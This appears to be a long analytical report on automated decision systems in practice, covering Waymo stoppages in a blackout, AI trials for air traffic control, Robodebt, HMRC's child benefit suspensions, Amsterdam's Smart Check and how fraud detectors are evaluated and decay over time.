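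In its filing, Waymo called the blackout a novel challenge. But Axios reported that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said in the days after the event that it was not an unusual case at all, because California often loses power. The city's records support her on at least one point. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline, totalling 38 minutes, but got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. Waymo could therefore have known six months before the blackout that its hotline did not work well in an emergency. At a hearing in 2026, Sam Cooper of Waymo conceded that the company had not performed well in this respect, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

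Waymo could have tested the hotline and the assistants without a blackout by having several hundred parked cars send requests within a few minutes and measuring how long the answers took. Koopman recommends mock disasters with city officials. San Francisco asked the CPUC to require emergency plans, with stricter rules for larger fleets.

### What regulators did

In April 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles announced rules that address several of these problems (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. When officials close an area, companies have two minutes to direct their cars out of it. The department can also limit the size of a fleet or ban it from driving in certain weather.

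These rules address operation at scale more directly than the mileage requirement in the same package. That requirement makes companies test passenger cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply for commercial use. A company can cover that distance with too few cars to overload a support centre. The two-minute rule also has a gap, because it requires companies to send an instruction, but a car stuck behind another stopped car can't obey it.

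In July the federal road safety agency wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency services, as Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports. In September California's governor signed a law that requires companies to notify local governments of systemwide failures and to have technicians nearby who can attend to incidents. Most of the law does not take effect until July 2028.

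The law also introduces penalties for cars that block emergency workers for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). That threshold might cover the ambulance in December, but shorter delays can also be dangerous in a house fire. The CPUC has moved more slowly on the city's request. Its *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September, has sections on exemptions, permits, operating areas and airports, but none on emergency plans.

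### Floods and fireworks

Other events in 2026 affected many cars at once. In May, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some had driven into flooded roads in Texas, and suspended service in five southern cities. It updated the software but later had to pause service in Atlanta when another car drove into a flooded street, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026). On 4 July, crowds and road closures after a fireworks display trapped about a dozen Waymo cars in San Francisco. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that some were stuck until their batteries ran out.

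On 18 November a storm flooded streets in San Francisco. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand, but the mayor said at least five cars still got stuck (Infobae, *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco*, 2026). One passenger waited half an hour in a flooded junction before Waymo's staff managed to move the car remotely. Unlike the cars in the blackout, these had to judge how deep the water was, and the software that helps them cross dark junctions was no use for that.

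Five days later, Waymo stopped its Bay Area service at four in the morning, before the worst of another storm arrived. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) quotes the company as saying it wanted to keep roads clear for emergency crews. Koopman thought it should have stopped service in the blackout too. Stopping in advance works for a forecast storm but not for an earthquake. It also removes a form of transport when people may need it most, a problem that will grow if more of them give up their own cars.

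### Stalled cars and the crash record

None of this contradicts the evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. The company's figures imply about 15 fewer injury crashes a week than human drivers would have over the same five million miles. A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found that the vast majority of incidents with Waymo vehicles caused no injuries.

But crash statistics cover only collisions, so they omit a stationary car that delays an ambulance by 40 minutes, even if the patient dies. San Francisco's filing does not include what happened to the patient in December, so we can't measure that harm on the same scale as the crashes. A rough comparison still suggests that the cars did much more good than harm over the year, unless delays to emergency services were far more common or deadly than the records show.

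A regulator does not have to choose between preventing crashes and preventing stoppages, because better staffing, suspending service earlier and realistic drills would prevent many stoppages without making the cars drive any worse. The balance between crashes avoided and harm from stoppages could also change as fleets grow, since the number of crashes avoided rises roughly in proportion to miles driven, while stopped cars can do disproportionately more harm once there are enough of them to block each other and the main roads.

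### Testing AI in air traffic control

A driverless car that is unsure what to do can stop, even if in a bad place, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so researchers test AI for air traffic control in simulation first. In Project Bluebird, NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter have built a computer model of UK airspace in which AI agents give instructions to simulated aircraft. Researchers can use it to rehearse thousands of conflicts between aircraft without danger, but the simulated pilots and weather behave only as the modellers expect.

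A natural next step is a shadow trial, in which the AI receives live data and recommends instructions that nobody sends to the pilots. Experts can compare each recommendation with what the human controller did, but the comparison becomes less informative over time. If the AI would turn an aircraft left at 10:00 and the controller turns it right, the AI's later recommendations are for traffic that the controller has arranged. A shadow trial can therefore show that the AI makes sensible individual decisions, but not that it could manage the traffic that an hour of its own decisions would create.

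The San Francisco blackout suggests a test of what happens when controllers have to take over from the AI. If AI support lets each controller manage 20 aircraft instead of 10, and it fails everywhere at once, every controller has twice as many aircraft as she can handle alone, and her colleagues may be too busy to help. In the 2023 failure, stored flight data gave NATS time to reduce the number of flights. Testers should switch off the AI in a simulator at the busiest time of day, without warning the controllers, and measure how long they take to restore a safe amount of traffic.

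Trials in a single sector of airspace also need careful interpretation. If the AI delays aircraft before passing them on, its own sector becomes calmer and the next one busier, much as the 400 drivers with the app saved time partly by delaying the others. Controllers in the next sector may cope when only one adjacent sector uses the AI. Before a second sector gets it, testers would need to measure the workload on both sides of the boundary and simulate two AI systems that each shift delays to the other.

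## Bureaucracy: automated decisions in public offices

Public offices can pass work to each other, as neighbouring air traffic sectors do. When a tax office asks thousands of parents to prove where they live, schools and doctors have to write letters for them, and the tax office's phone lines fill up. What happens to one family depends on the rules, the databases that describe the family, the queue its case joins, the judgement of the official handling it, and whether the family replies or appeals.

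The parts of a public office affect one another. A longer queue leaves officials less time for each case, so they make more mistakes, and people who appeal join another queue. Offices also borrow data that another agency collected for a different purpose, so a figure that is correct in its original database can be misleading in the new one.

### Gershenson's model of an office

*Towards Self-organizing Bureaucracies* (Gershenson, 2018) models a bureaucracy as a network of agents, which can be people, departments or ministries. To complete a task, an agent needs answers from several others. The agent takes one time step to send its requests and one to combine the answers. While it waits, it answers requests from its own queue, one per step.

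Gershenson linked the agents mostly at random and counted how many tasks they completed per step. Typically a few agents had long queues and many had short ones. Every 1,000 steps he changed one link. He found the agent with the longest queue and redirected the agent that was waiting longest among its dependents to the agent with the shortest queue. In networks of 15 agents, a few such changes usually brought performance close to the best level he observed, although networks with many links needed more.

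Suppose four caseworkers in a small office all need answers from the same records clerk, who can answer one request a day, while a second clerk has nothing to do. Together the caseworkers finish one case a day. If one of them switches to the second clerk, they finish two a day.

Gershenson calls his simulation a toy model. Every agent works at the same speed, and any agent can answer any request, whereas a real office can't send a difficult payroll question to whoever is free. The model also gives the same credit for right and wrong answers, so a program that instantly rejected every visa application would score very well. Gershenson suggests automating routine decisions, including some on visas, to reduce delays. The simulation supports the claim that removing bottlenecks speeds up work, but it can't show how many wrong decisions automation would cause.

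Some of his advice would help with that. He proposes measuring how often the same person has to contact an office, which should rise when people are trying to correct mistakes. He also recommends simulating radical changes before introducing them gradually alongside the old method, so officials can compare the two.

### Robodebt

Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that Australian law bases many benefit payments on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. But employers report income to the tax office for longer periods. The Department of Human Services had long compared the two sets of records to find possible overpayments. According to the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), compliance officers then reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand.

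In 2015 the department began a pilot of the scheme that became known as Robodebt. After it moved online in September 2016, it generally worked like this:

1. Software compared the income a recipient had reported with the income her employer had reported.
2. If the amounts differed, the department told her to explain the difference online.
3. If she did not respond, could not explain it or accepted the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period. Extracts from the official inquiry's report on the website of Self-Employed Australia describe this step, called income averaging.
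4. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit she had received, the department claimed the difference as a debt.
5. If she still did not respond, debt collectors could pursue her, and the department could take her tax refund.

A hypothetical benefit pays 500 dollars a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100. Mia works from July to December and claims nothing. In January she stops working, becomes a student and starts receiving the benefit. Her employer reports paying her 26,000 dollars for the financial year, which runs from July to June, but does not say when she left.

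| Per fortnight, in dollars | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | 2,000 | 0 |
| Benefit received | 0 | 500 |
| Averaged income | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | No claim | 50 |
| Apparent overpayment | 0 | 450 |

Mia appears to owe 13 × 450 = 5,850 dollars, but she owes nothing. She reported her income honestly, her employer's total is right, and the software divided it correctly.

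Such errors don't cancel out across many recipients, because people tend to claim benefits when they are earning little. Averaging moves income from the months when they worked into the months when they needed help. A researcher who wrote an expert report for the inquiry writes on Austaxpolicy that students are especially likely to be affected, because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

The department's earlier reviews had tested whether a mismatch was a good reason to open a file. They could not show that averaging gave the right debt, because officers had looked for other information before deciding. Testing the calculation tool alone would not have revealed the problem either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) points out that the calculation had not changed, but the information going into it had. A more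 useful test would have compared averaged debts with real ones for people whose payslips the department already held.

The averaging error became harmful at the third step, when the department treated silence as agreement. Under the old process, an officer might have noticed that Mia had left her job. Now Mia had to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from several years earlier, although the department had the power to demand them itself. If she had moved house and missed the letter, she could owe 5,850 dollars by default.

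By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, but the government kept relying solely on averaging until November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled the debts that averaging had produced. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the department's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. It also examined why lawyers, the appeals tribunal and the Ombudsman had not stopped the scheme. A successful appeal cancels one person's debt, but the software will make the same mistake with the next person unless someone changes the rule. The commission therefore recommended a system for alerting senior officials to important tribunal decisions, and better ways for front-line staff to report problems.

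### The UK child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants normally have to live in the UK, but HMRC might not contact them between a child's birth and 16th birthday. If a family moves abroad without telling HMRC, the payments can continue for years.

In 2024 HMRC piloted a search for such families in Home Office travel data. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains why these data were incomplete. They came mainly from details that airlines collect before departure, so they included people who had cancelled their trips. They also covered only flights, so a parent who flew to France and returned by ferry could appear never to have come back. The Home Office warned HMRC not to rely on the data alone.

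For the pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC removed 79 for reasons such as the claimant's death. Experienced staff then checked payroll records and removed another 527 who appeared to have jobs in the UK. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them for evidence. It eventually found 61% of them ineligible, a higher share than in its other child benefit checks. HMRC had therefore suspended payments to over 1,400 families who were entitled to them.

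HMRC began the full rollout in August 2025 with a different process.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll check | Before suspension | At the end of the enquiry |
| Travel data searched | 12 months | Five years |
| Questions for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area | 14 | 73 |
| Claimants suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |

HMRC moved the payroll check because experienced staff were not available in time and it considered the check too difficult for the temporary staff who replaced them. In *Child Benefit*, a written answer to Parliament, the responsible minister, Tomlinson (2026), said only that HMRC had wanted to streamline the process. The longer form was meant to establish whether people who had moved to Europe still qualified under the UK's withdrawal agreement with the EU. Gershenson had criticised forms that ask everyone about circumstances that apply to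 only a few. Nobody at HMRC had planned the longer search period, which allowed a parent to come under suspicion for an absence before the child was born, and HMRC noticed it only after the rollout had begun.

The pilot was therefore misleading because HMRC had not tested the process it rolled out, which is a simpler reason than interference between the people in the pilot. HMRC staff changed the payroll check and the form at a workshop. No senior official was in charge of the whole scheme, and the government board that approved the data sharing was not responsible for what HMRC did with the matches.

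By 27 July 2026, HMRC had closed about 23,700 of the cases. Its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told Parliament that about 14,400 of the claimants were eligible and 9,300 were not.

Dropping the early payroll check explains only part of this. When HMRC ran a simplified check on the suspended claimants in autumn 2025, it cleared 5,327, or about 37% of those who turned out to be eligible. If the original check would have found roughly the same people, some 9,000 eligible families would still have lost their payments for a time. Most of the bad matches caused harm because HMRC suspended payments before asking any questions. According to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, the argument in an internal document was that suspension would prompt people to get in touch. Since March 2026, HMRC has given claimants a month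 to reply before it stops any money, so for most families a bad match now means some paperwork rather than lost income.

The data were especially poor for Northern Ireland, where people can fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and cross an open land border. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants there, and 744 of them (90%) were eligible. If Northern Ireland had the same share of cases in the pilot, about 127 pilot cases came from there, probably enough to reveal the problem if HMRC had looked at results by region.

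### Noticing and measuring the errors

HMRC changed its process within two to four weeks of problems emerging, far sooner than the Australian government did. It could have noticed them slightly earlier. The calls it handled rose from about four a week for every 100 open enquiries in mid-September 2025 to 13 two weeks later, but HMRC did not realise it needed to act until mid-October. It had no targets for claimants' experience. Total complaints about child benefit checks did not rise, so anyone who looked only at complaints would have missed the problem.

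The early results were also misleading. In December 2025, only 8% of the closed cases involved ineligible claimants, but by February the figure was 41%. Eligible parents who had lost their payments had a strong reason to reply quickly, while people who had left the country often did not reply. In January, PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported that HMRC had found just under 5% of the suspended claimants to be non-compliant. But 5,600 cases were still open, and because those claimants had not answered, HMRC assumed they had gone abroad.

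Even the final 39% is uncertain. Some people who never replied may have been eligible, since HMRC ended their payments without any evidence from them. Some people who confirmed by phone, without documents, that they lived in the UK may have kept payments they weren't eligible for. Marks reports that almost half of the cases closed since the restart in March involved ineligible claimants, but HMRC had closed only about 650 of nearly 4,100, so that share could also change a lot.

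### Unlawfulness and poor management

Neither scheme needed AI. Robodebt compared records and divided a number, while the British scheme matched two databases. HMRC says its staff, not software, decided to suspend each payment.

Complexity also doesn't fully explain the harm. In early 2015, before Robodebt began, officials in Australia's Department of Social Services warned that the scheme might need a change in the law. According to the Law Society Journal's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*, the Royal Commission found that the proposal later sent to Cabinet was misleading. Anyone who worked through a case like Mia's could have predicted the averaging error, so Robodebt is weak evidence for the premise that nobody can list the relevant interactions in advance. HMRC also knew about the main weaknesses in its travel data, and the National Audit Office attributes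 the rollout's problems largely to weak governance and risk management.

The idea behind the British scheme was still reasonable. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved about £60 million, and the National Audit Office encourages it to keep trying new ways to find fraud and error. HMRC could have used the same data to find many of the same overpayments with much less harm if it had had the payroll check in place and given claimants time to reply before suspending payments.

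In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. A risk-scoring model helped select applications for officials to check, and one factor it used was whether applicants were Dutch citizens. But much of the damage came from a very strict interpretation of the law, under which a family could have to repay a whole year's benefit because of a small mistake. A more accurate model might have led to fewer false accusations, but it would not have made those repayment demands fairer.

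### Language models and predictive tools

Public agencies now use language models, often to draft and summarise documents. In 2025 the UK's Government Digital Service reported on a trial in which 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade published an evaluation the same year and found no firm evidence that the time saved had made its staff more productive.

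These findings are compatible, because people can save time on one task without the office completing more work. In Gershenson's model, the agents with long queues delay all the others. If claimants are waiting for a medical assessment, a caseworker who writes letters faster won't shorten their wait. A trial in a benefits office should therefore measure how long claims take from start to finish and how many decisions officials later reverse, as well as the minutes staff save.

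Some predictive tools do not get far enough to have measurable effects on the public. *Beyond Model Readiness* describes two such tools in a large public school system. One estimates children's body measurements from photographs so that schools can refer those who may need help. Its developers had an early model within two months, but then needed more than six months to arrange data collection at additional schools. By 2026 it had reached about a dozen schools.

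The other tool analyses recordings of children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. Its developers had abandoned an earlier project because the data they needed did not exist. Before a wider rollout, internal reviewers wanted a comparison with existing screening methods, a procedure for referring children to specialists, and limits on who could see a child's score. The paper does not report whether either tool improved children's health or reading. Amsterdam did test a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate, and abandoned it after a pilot.

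### Whether a human reviewer fixes the problem

A common safeguard is to have an official check the machine's output before anyone acts on it. This worked fairly well in the HMRC pilot because the reviewers knew how to interpret payroll records, which could contradict the travel data. In the rollout, staff still made every decision to suspend payments, but without the payroll check they had little evidence besides the match itself. About 61% of the people whose payments they suspended turned out to be eligible.

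Reviewers also need to know how often the machine is wrong. MITRE's *We're Not Done Yet* describes a voice recognition system that the UK used from 2014 to detect fraud in English tests for immigrants. Employees checked each recording that the system flagged, but they had too little training, and the government did not understand how high the error rate was. The government cancelled thousands of visas and deported some people by mistake.

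Some evidence points the other way. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. The staff see a risk score for each report, and for a time a technical fault made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. Unlike HMRC's staff, they could compare the score with the details of the report and other records.

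A heavy caseload can remove this advantage. In the busiest week of the first rollout, HMRC opened 5,240 new enquiries. Suppose a program flags 1,000 families, 400 of them wrongly. If an official spends half an hour on each file and notices 80% of the errors, the review takes 500 hours and 80 families wrongly lose their benefit. If she has only five minutes per file and notices 20%, the review takes about 83 hours and 320 families wrongly lose it. An agency that measures only cost and cases processed would prefer the quicker review.

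A more accurate program can also make review harder. If only 10 of the 1,000 flags are wrong, the official will see about 99 correct flags for every wrong one, and she may stop looking closely. This is called automation complacency, and it can also affect operators at a hydrogen station. The agency can measure it by secretly adding files with known errors to her queue and counting how many she catches, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans. The agency must make sure these files don't lead to real suspensions.

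### Assessing the institution's readiness

If results depend this much on staff and procedures, an agency should examine those as well as the model before a rollout. *Beyond Model Readiness* proposes assessing five things:

- **Operations:** whether someone has clear authority to approve the system, and whether it fits the daily work of the people who will use it.
- **Data:** whether the agency can lawfully and practically obtain data that represent the people it serves.
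- **Human oversight:** whether there are enough qualified reviewers with the power to overrule the system.
- **Money:** whether the budget covers maintenance and retraining after the pilot.
- **Law:** whether the agency has a legal basis for using the data, and whether people can challenge decisions.

In the assessment, a team that includes front-line staff and an outside reviewer decides whether the system is ready for internal validation, a limited pilot, wider use or none of these. The team does not produce a score, and it repeats the assessment at each stage.

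This might have helped HMRC, which had qualified reviewers for a pilot in 2024 but not for a full rollout in the summer of 2025. A new assessment should have led it to wait or to open fewer cases. The National Audit Office similarly recommends that HMRC reassess the risks, costs and benefits if it can't staff a scheme as planned.

It is less clear that the assessment would have stopped Robodebt. The question about law was the right one, and officials had already raised it. But people willing to give Cabinet a misleading proposal could also have given misleading answers in the assessment. An outside reviewer would help only if she could see the legal advice and take concerns to someone with the power to stop the scheme.

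The proposal is also untested. It is based on the two school tools, which stalled before wide use, so it provides no evidence that institutions that pass the assessment cause less harm than those that fail. While an agency prepares for a strict assessment, children may also wait longer for help and overpayments may continue.

When HMRC restarted its checks in March 2026, it opened only 50 enquiries a week at first. A separate team checked how staff had handled every case, and staff phoned claimants to find out whether they had understood the letters. HMRC could therefore measure the office's capacity instead of relying on managers' judgement that it was ready. But at 50 a week, it would have needed about nine years to open as many enquiries as it had in the first rollout. HMRC has since increased the pace, and each increase puts more pressure on reviewers and phone lines, so it needs to keep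 checking that the quality of decisions doesn't fall.

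## Fraud detection: rare cases, missing labels and adversaries

HMRC suspended payments to more eligible families than ineligible ones, which can easily happen when an organisation searches a large population for something rare. Suppose a bank processes one million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments. That makes 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of the alarms are right. If the number of frauds halves and the detector stays the same, there are 450 correct alarms and 9,995 false ones, and the share of correct alarms falls to about 4%.

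In general, if a share p of payments is fraudulent, and the detector flags a share r of the frauds and a share f of the honest payments, the share of alarms that are right is:

rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

This share is called precision, and r is called recall. Precision depends on how common fraud is, so a test set with a different mix of cases can give a very misleading figure.

| | 1,000 frauds in a million payments | 500 frauds in a million payments | Test set with 1,000 frauds and 1,000 honest payments |
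|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 900 | 450 | 900 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 9,995 | 10 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 4.3% | 98.9% |

Balanced test sets contain enough frauds to measure recall well, but testers have to recalculate precision for the real fraud rate. Accuracy is also a poor guide, because this detector classifies 99% of payments correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly.

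For half its alarms to be correct, the bank would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.09%. Some honest payments look just like fraudulent ones in the data, so the bank may not be able to do this without missing more frauds.

### Cases without labels

Investigators rarely have time to check every alarm. Suppose the bank's staff can check 1,000 of the 10,890. If they choose at random, they will find about 83 frauds. If they start with the highest scores, and half of the top 1,000 are frauds, they will find 500. Another detector might catch only 80% of frauds overall but have 600 frauds among its top 1,000. This bank would do better with that detector, although it would score lower on a test of recall alone.

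Investigators' choices also determine which cases get a label, a record of whether the case was fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) argues that insurers usually investigate the most suspicious claims and can therefore learn the wrong characteristics of fraud. For example, if an insurer investigates only young drivers, every fraud it confirms will involve a young driver. A model trained on these cases will associate fraud with youth, no matter how many older drivers commit fraud.

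Some systems try to learn quickly from investigators' checks. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that combines two classifiers. One learns from recent alarms that investigators have checked, and the other learns from labels that arrive later. The investigators' labels help the system adapt to new kinds of fraud, but they cover only payments that it had already flagged as suspicious.

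Many labels arrive late. When a cardholder disputes a payment, the bank may reverse it. According to *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018), online shops often learn of these reversals late, whereas their own reviewers decide within minutes or hours. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay in a real card system. Within an hour of the first fraud, 1% of the fraudulent cards were blocked, and within a day, 30% were. Blocking a large majority took up to a week or ten days.

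Suppose our bank evaluates its detector after one day, when it has learned of about 30% of the frauds, and counts all other payments as honest. It will recognise only about 270 of the 900 correct alarms and conclude that its precision is 2.5%. Waiting ten days would remove most of this error. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains when waiting is enough. If neither the model's decisions nor the true labels affect which labels arrive and when, an estimate from the labels received so far is only out of date, but otherwise it can be biased.

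Waiting doesn't help with blocked payments, because the bank may never learn whether they were fraudulent. If it records all of them as fraud, the detector appears to raise no false alarms, even though 9,990 of the payments were honest. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulated a fraud detection system with this problem. Its operator would have believed that it wrongly flagged 5% of honest cases, but the true rate was much higher. Retraining on these records can make the problem worse, because the model learns to treat honest payments of this type as fraud. The new records then seem to confirm the earlier decisions, as in the urn model of policing.

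### How quickly detectors decay

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued during the COVID-19 pandemic that machine learning struggles most when people have an incentive to subvert it, as fraudsters do. A thief whose 900-dollar payments keep failing can try 400 dollars the next day, learning something about the detector from each attempt.

Some of the clearest evidence of this adaptation comes from English language tests, where some people memorise answers with gaps to fill in. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (2025) describes software that detects such answers. Detections jumped with each new version and then declined over the following months. After the first version, staff read recent answers and monitored social media, and found that test takers had changed their behaviour. A decline alone could also mean that fewer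 people were cheating.

Some malware automatically generates new web addresses through which criminals can control it, so defenders train models to recognise these addresses. *DRIFT* (2026) tested three such models on addresses from years after their training data. Models trained on recent data had fairly low error rates at first but became much worse within one or two years. Retraining them every year helped only briefly.

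The evidence on fraud shows that detectors' performance decays, but not always why. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested a fraud detector over four successive periods without updating it. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 24%, and its area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) fell by 46%. The steepest decline came as the fraud rate dropped from 3.49% to 3.13%. This drop would reduce the precision of an unchanged detector by at most about 11%, so it can't explain the whole decline. Retraining improved the F1 score by 6% to 10% but did not stop the decay. We can't tell from these numbers how much of the decay was due to fraudsters deliberately avoiding detection.

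Faster retraining may help. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to assess risks in online shopping. The system starts retraining whenever its seven-day average performance falls 5% below the level it reached after the previous update. During 90 days of observation, one such drop occurred on day 32, and performance then rose for about a week. Performance settled at 86% after the first retraining and reached 87% after the second. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two cycles, and some of the recovery might have happened without retraining because retraining starts after a bad period.

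*FraudFox* (2026) tests adaptation with artificial data. The system combines two detectors, one nearly perfect and one nearly useless, which suddenly swap roles. A version that cannot adapt keeps making mistakes. Two adaptive versions recover, and the one that gradually forgets old data recovers faster. However, a system that has forgotten an old trick may have to relearn it if fraudsters use it again.

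*ChequeMark* (2026) describes a detector for fraud in business deposits whose developers had not yet deployed a system for retraining it. They propose an alert if the 30-day average of PR-AUC falls by more than 5%, and another if important features of the deposits change significantly. The first alert needs labels, so it may come late. The second doesn't, but it could miss even a complete change in fraudsters' methods, because frauds make up so little of the data.

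Fraudsters can also use AI to adapt faster. A language model can write hundreds of different invoices or messages in minutes, and the fraudster can see which ones get through. If this cuts the time it takes to evade a detector from a month to a day, monthly retraining will be too slow. It is hard to measure how common this already is, because the record of a fraudulent payment doesn't show whether the fraudster used AI.

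### Suspected tax evaders in Mexico

Gershenson encountered both missing labels and adaptation in his work on tax evasion. He co-wrote *Identifying tax evasion in Mexico with tools from network science* (Zumaya, Guerrero and colleagues, 2021) as part of a project advising the Mexican tax authority. The study looked for businesses that issue fake invoices. Such a business might invoice a client for consulting that never took place, so that the client can deduct the cost and pay less tax.

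Mexico has kept electronic records of taxable transactions since 2014. The researchers used about 6.8 billion monthly records of invoices between anonymised taxpayers from 2015 to 2018. About 7.6 million taxpayers had issued at least one invoice. The authorities had already identified 8,570 taxpayers as definite or alleged issuers of fake invoices, which is about 0.11% of the 7.6 million. The paper gives 0.0072%, which doesn't match its own counts.

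The researchers represented taxpayers as points in a network and invoices as arrows between them. They found that loops, in which A invoices B, B invoices C and C invoices A, were unusually common among known evaders and their clients. They also used two machine learning methods to find taxpayers whose invoices resembled those of known evaders:

- **A neural network** read each taxpayer's invoices in sequence, with a memory of earlier ones. The researchers trained it on 2,981 definite evaders and a million unclassified taxpayers, and repeated the evaders' records until the two groups were equally large.
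- **A random forest** combined the answers of 100 decision trees, each a series of questions about a taxpayer's invoices. It learned from 1,561 definite evaders and the same number of unclassified taxpayers.

In one test, the neural network flagged 448 of 500 definite evaders and 84 of 500 unclassified taxpayers. If all the unclassified taxpayers were honest, its precision was 84%. But half the taxpayers in this test were definite evaders. If the network flagged the same shares of Mexico's 7.6 million active taxpayers, it would flag nearly 1.3 million, and fewer than 1% of them would be known evaders. The researchers used a stricter threshold for their final list, and some of the unclassified taxpayers were presumably undetected evaders, so the true precision could be much higher, though the test cannot show by how much.

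A second test, on 1,000 alleged evaders, gave an F1 score of 0.94. It included no other taxpayers, so a program that flagged everyone would have scored a perfect 1.

The neural network flagged 149,921 unclassified taxpayers as suspects, and the random forest flagged 128,227. The two lists shared 43,650 taxpayers, whereas unrelated lists of these sizes would share only about 2,500. The methods had clearly found a similar pattern, but both were trained on the same invoices and the same list of evaders from the authorities, so they could also make the same mistakes.

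The invoice network provides more independent evidence, because the suspects were close to many known evaders in it and neither model had used this information. It still doesn't prove evasion, since an honest wholesaler with thousands of customers may also unknowingly trade with many evaders.

The taxpayers on this list are suspects rather than confirmed evaders. If the list contained 8,570 undetected evaders, as many as the authorities already knew about, four out of five of the people and companies on it would be innocent. The real proportion could be higher or lower.

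Zumaya and colleagues also estimated that the 7,677 suspects closest to known evaders evaded about 60.6 billion pesos a year in value added tax. The paper's summary gives a larger estimate of around 10 billion dollars a year for about 10,000 taxpayers. The calculations assume that all the suspects' invoices were fake, so the amount the authorities could recover might be much smaller.

The researchers themselves acknowledge that their models learned from evaders the authorities had found, so the models will miss people who use different methods. They also warn that criminals may change their behaviour in response, which would lead to an arms race. Since honest taxpayers can have similar statistics to evaders, the researchers want people to make the final decision.

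The tax authority could estimate the share of evaders on the list by auditing a random sample of the suspects. If it audited 400 and found 100 evaders, it could conclude that the share was about 21% to 29%, assuming its auditors made no mistakes.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had people check the applications its model flagged. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. An investigator can ask for an applicant's bank statements or visit her home, and over half of investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of incorrect applications.

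Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes how the city developed the model. The developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. They left out nationality, gender and age, and chose a type of model whose predictions are relatively easy to explain. They consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients. The council opposed the project, partly because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

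The city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts reinvestigated the cases it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

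Whether these numbers show bias depends on the definition. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, 33.3% of the non-Dutch and 39.6% of the Dutch had done nothing that deserved investigation. By the second measure, the Dutch were worse off. Amsterdam chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations equally.

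The developers then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and more to those whose cases had not, and doing the opposite for Western applicants. This removed most of the difference between nationalities. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers, so the city started a pilot with real consequences.

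The model processed nearly 1,600 applications in a 2023 pilot. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August. During the pilot, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women, as caseworkers had been before it.

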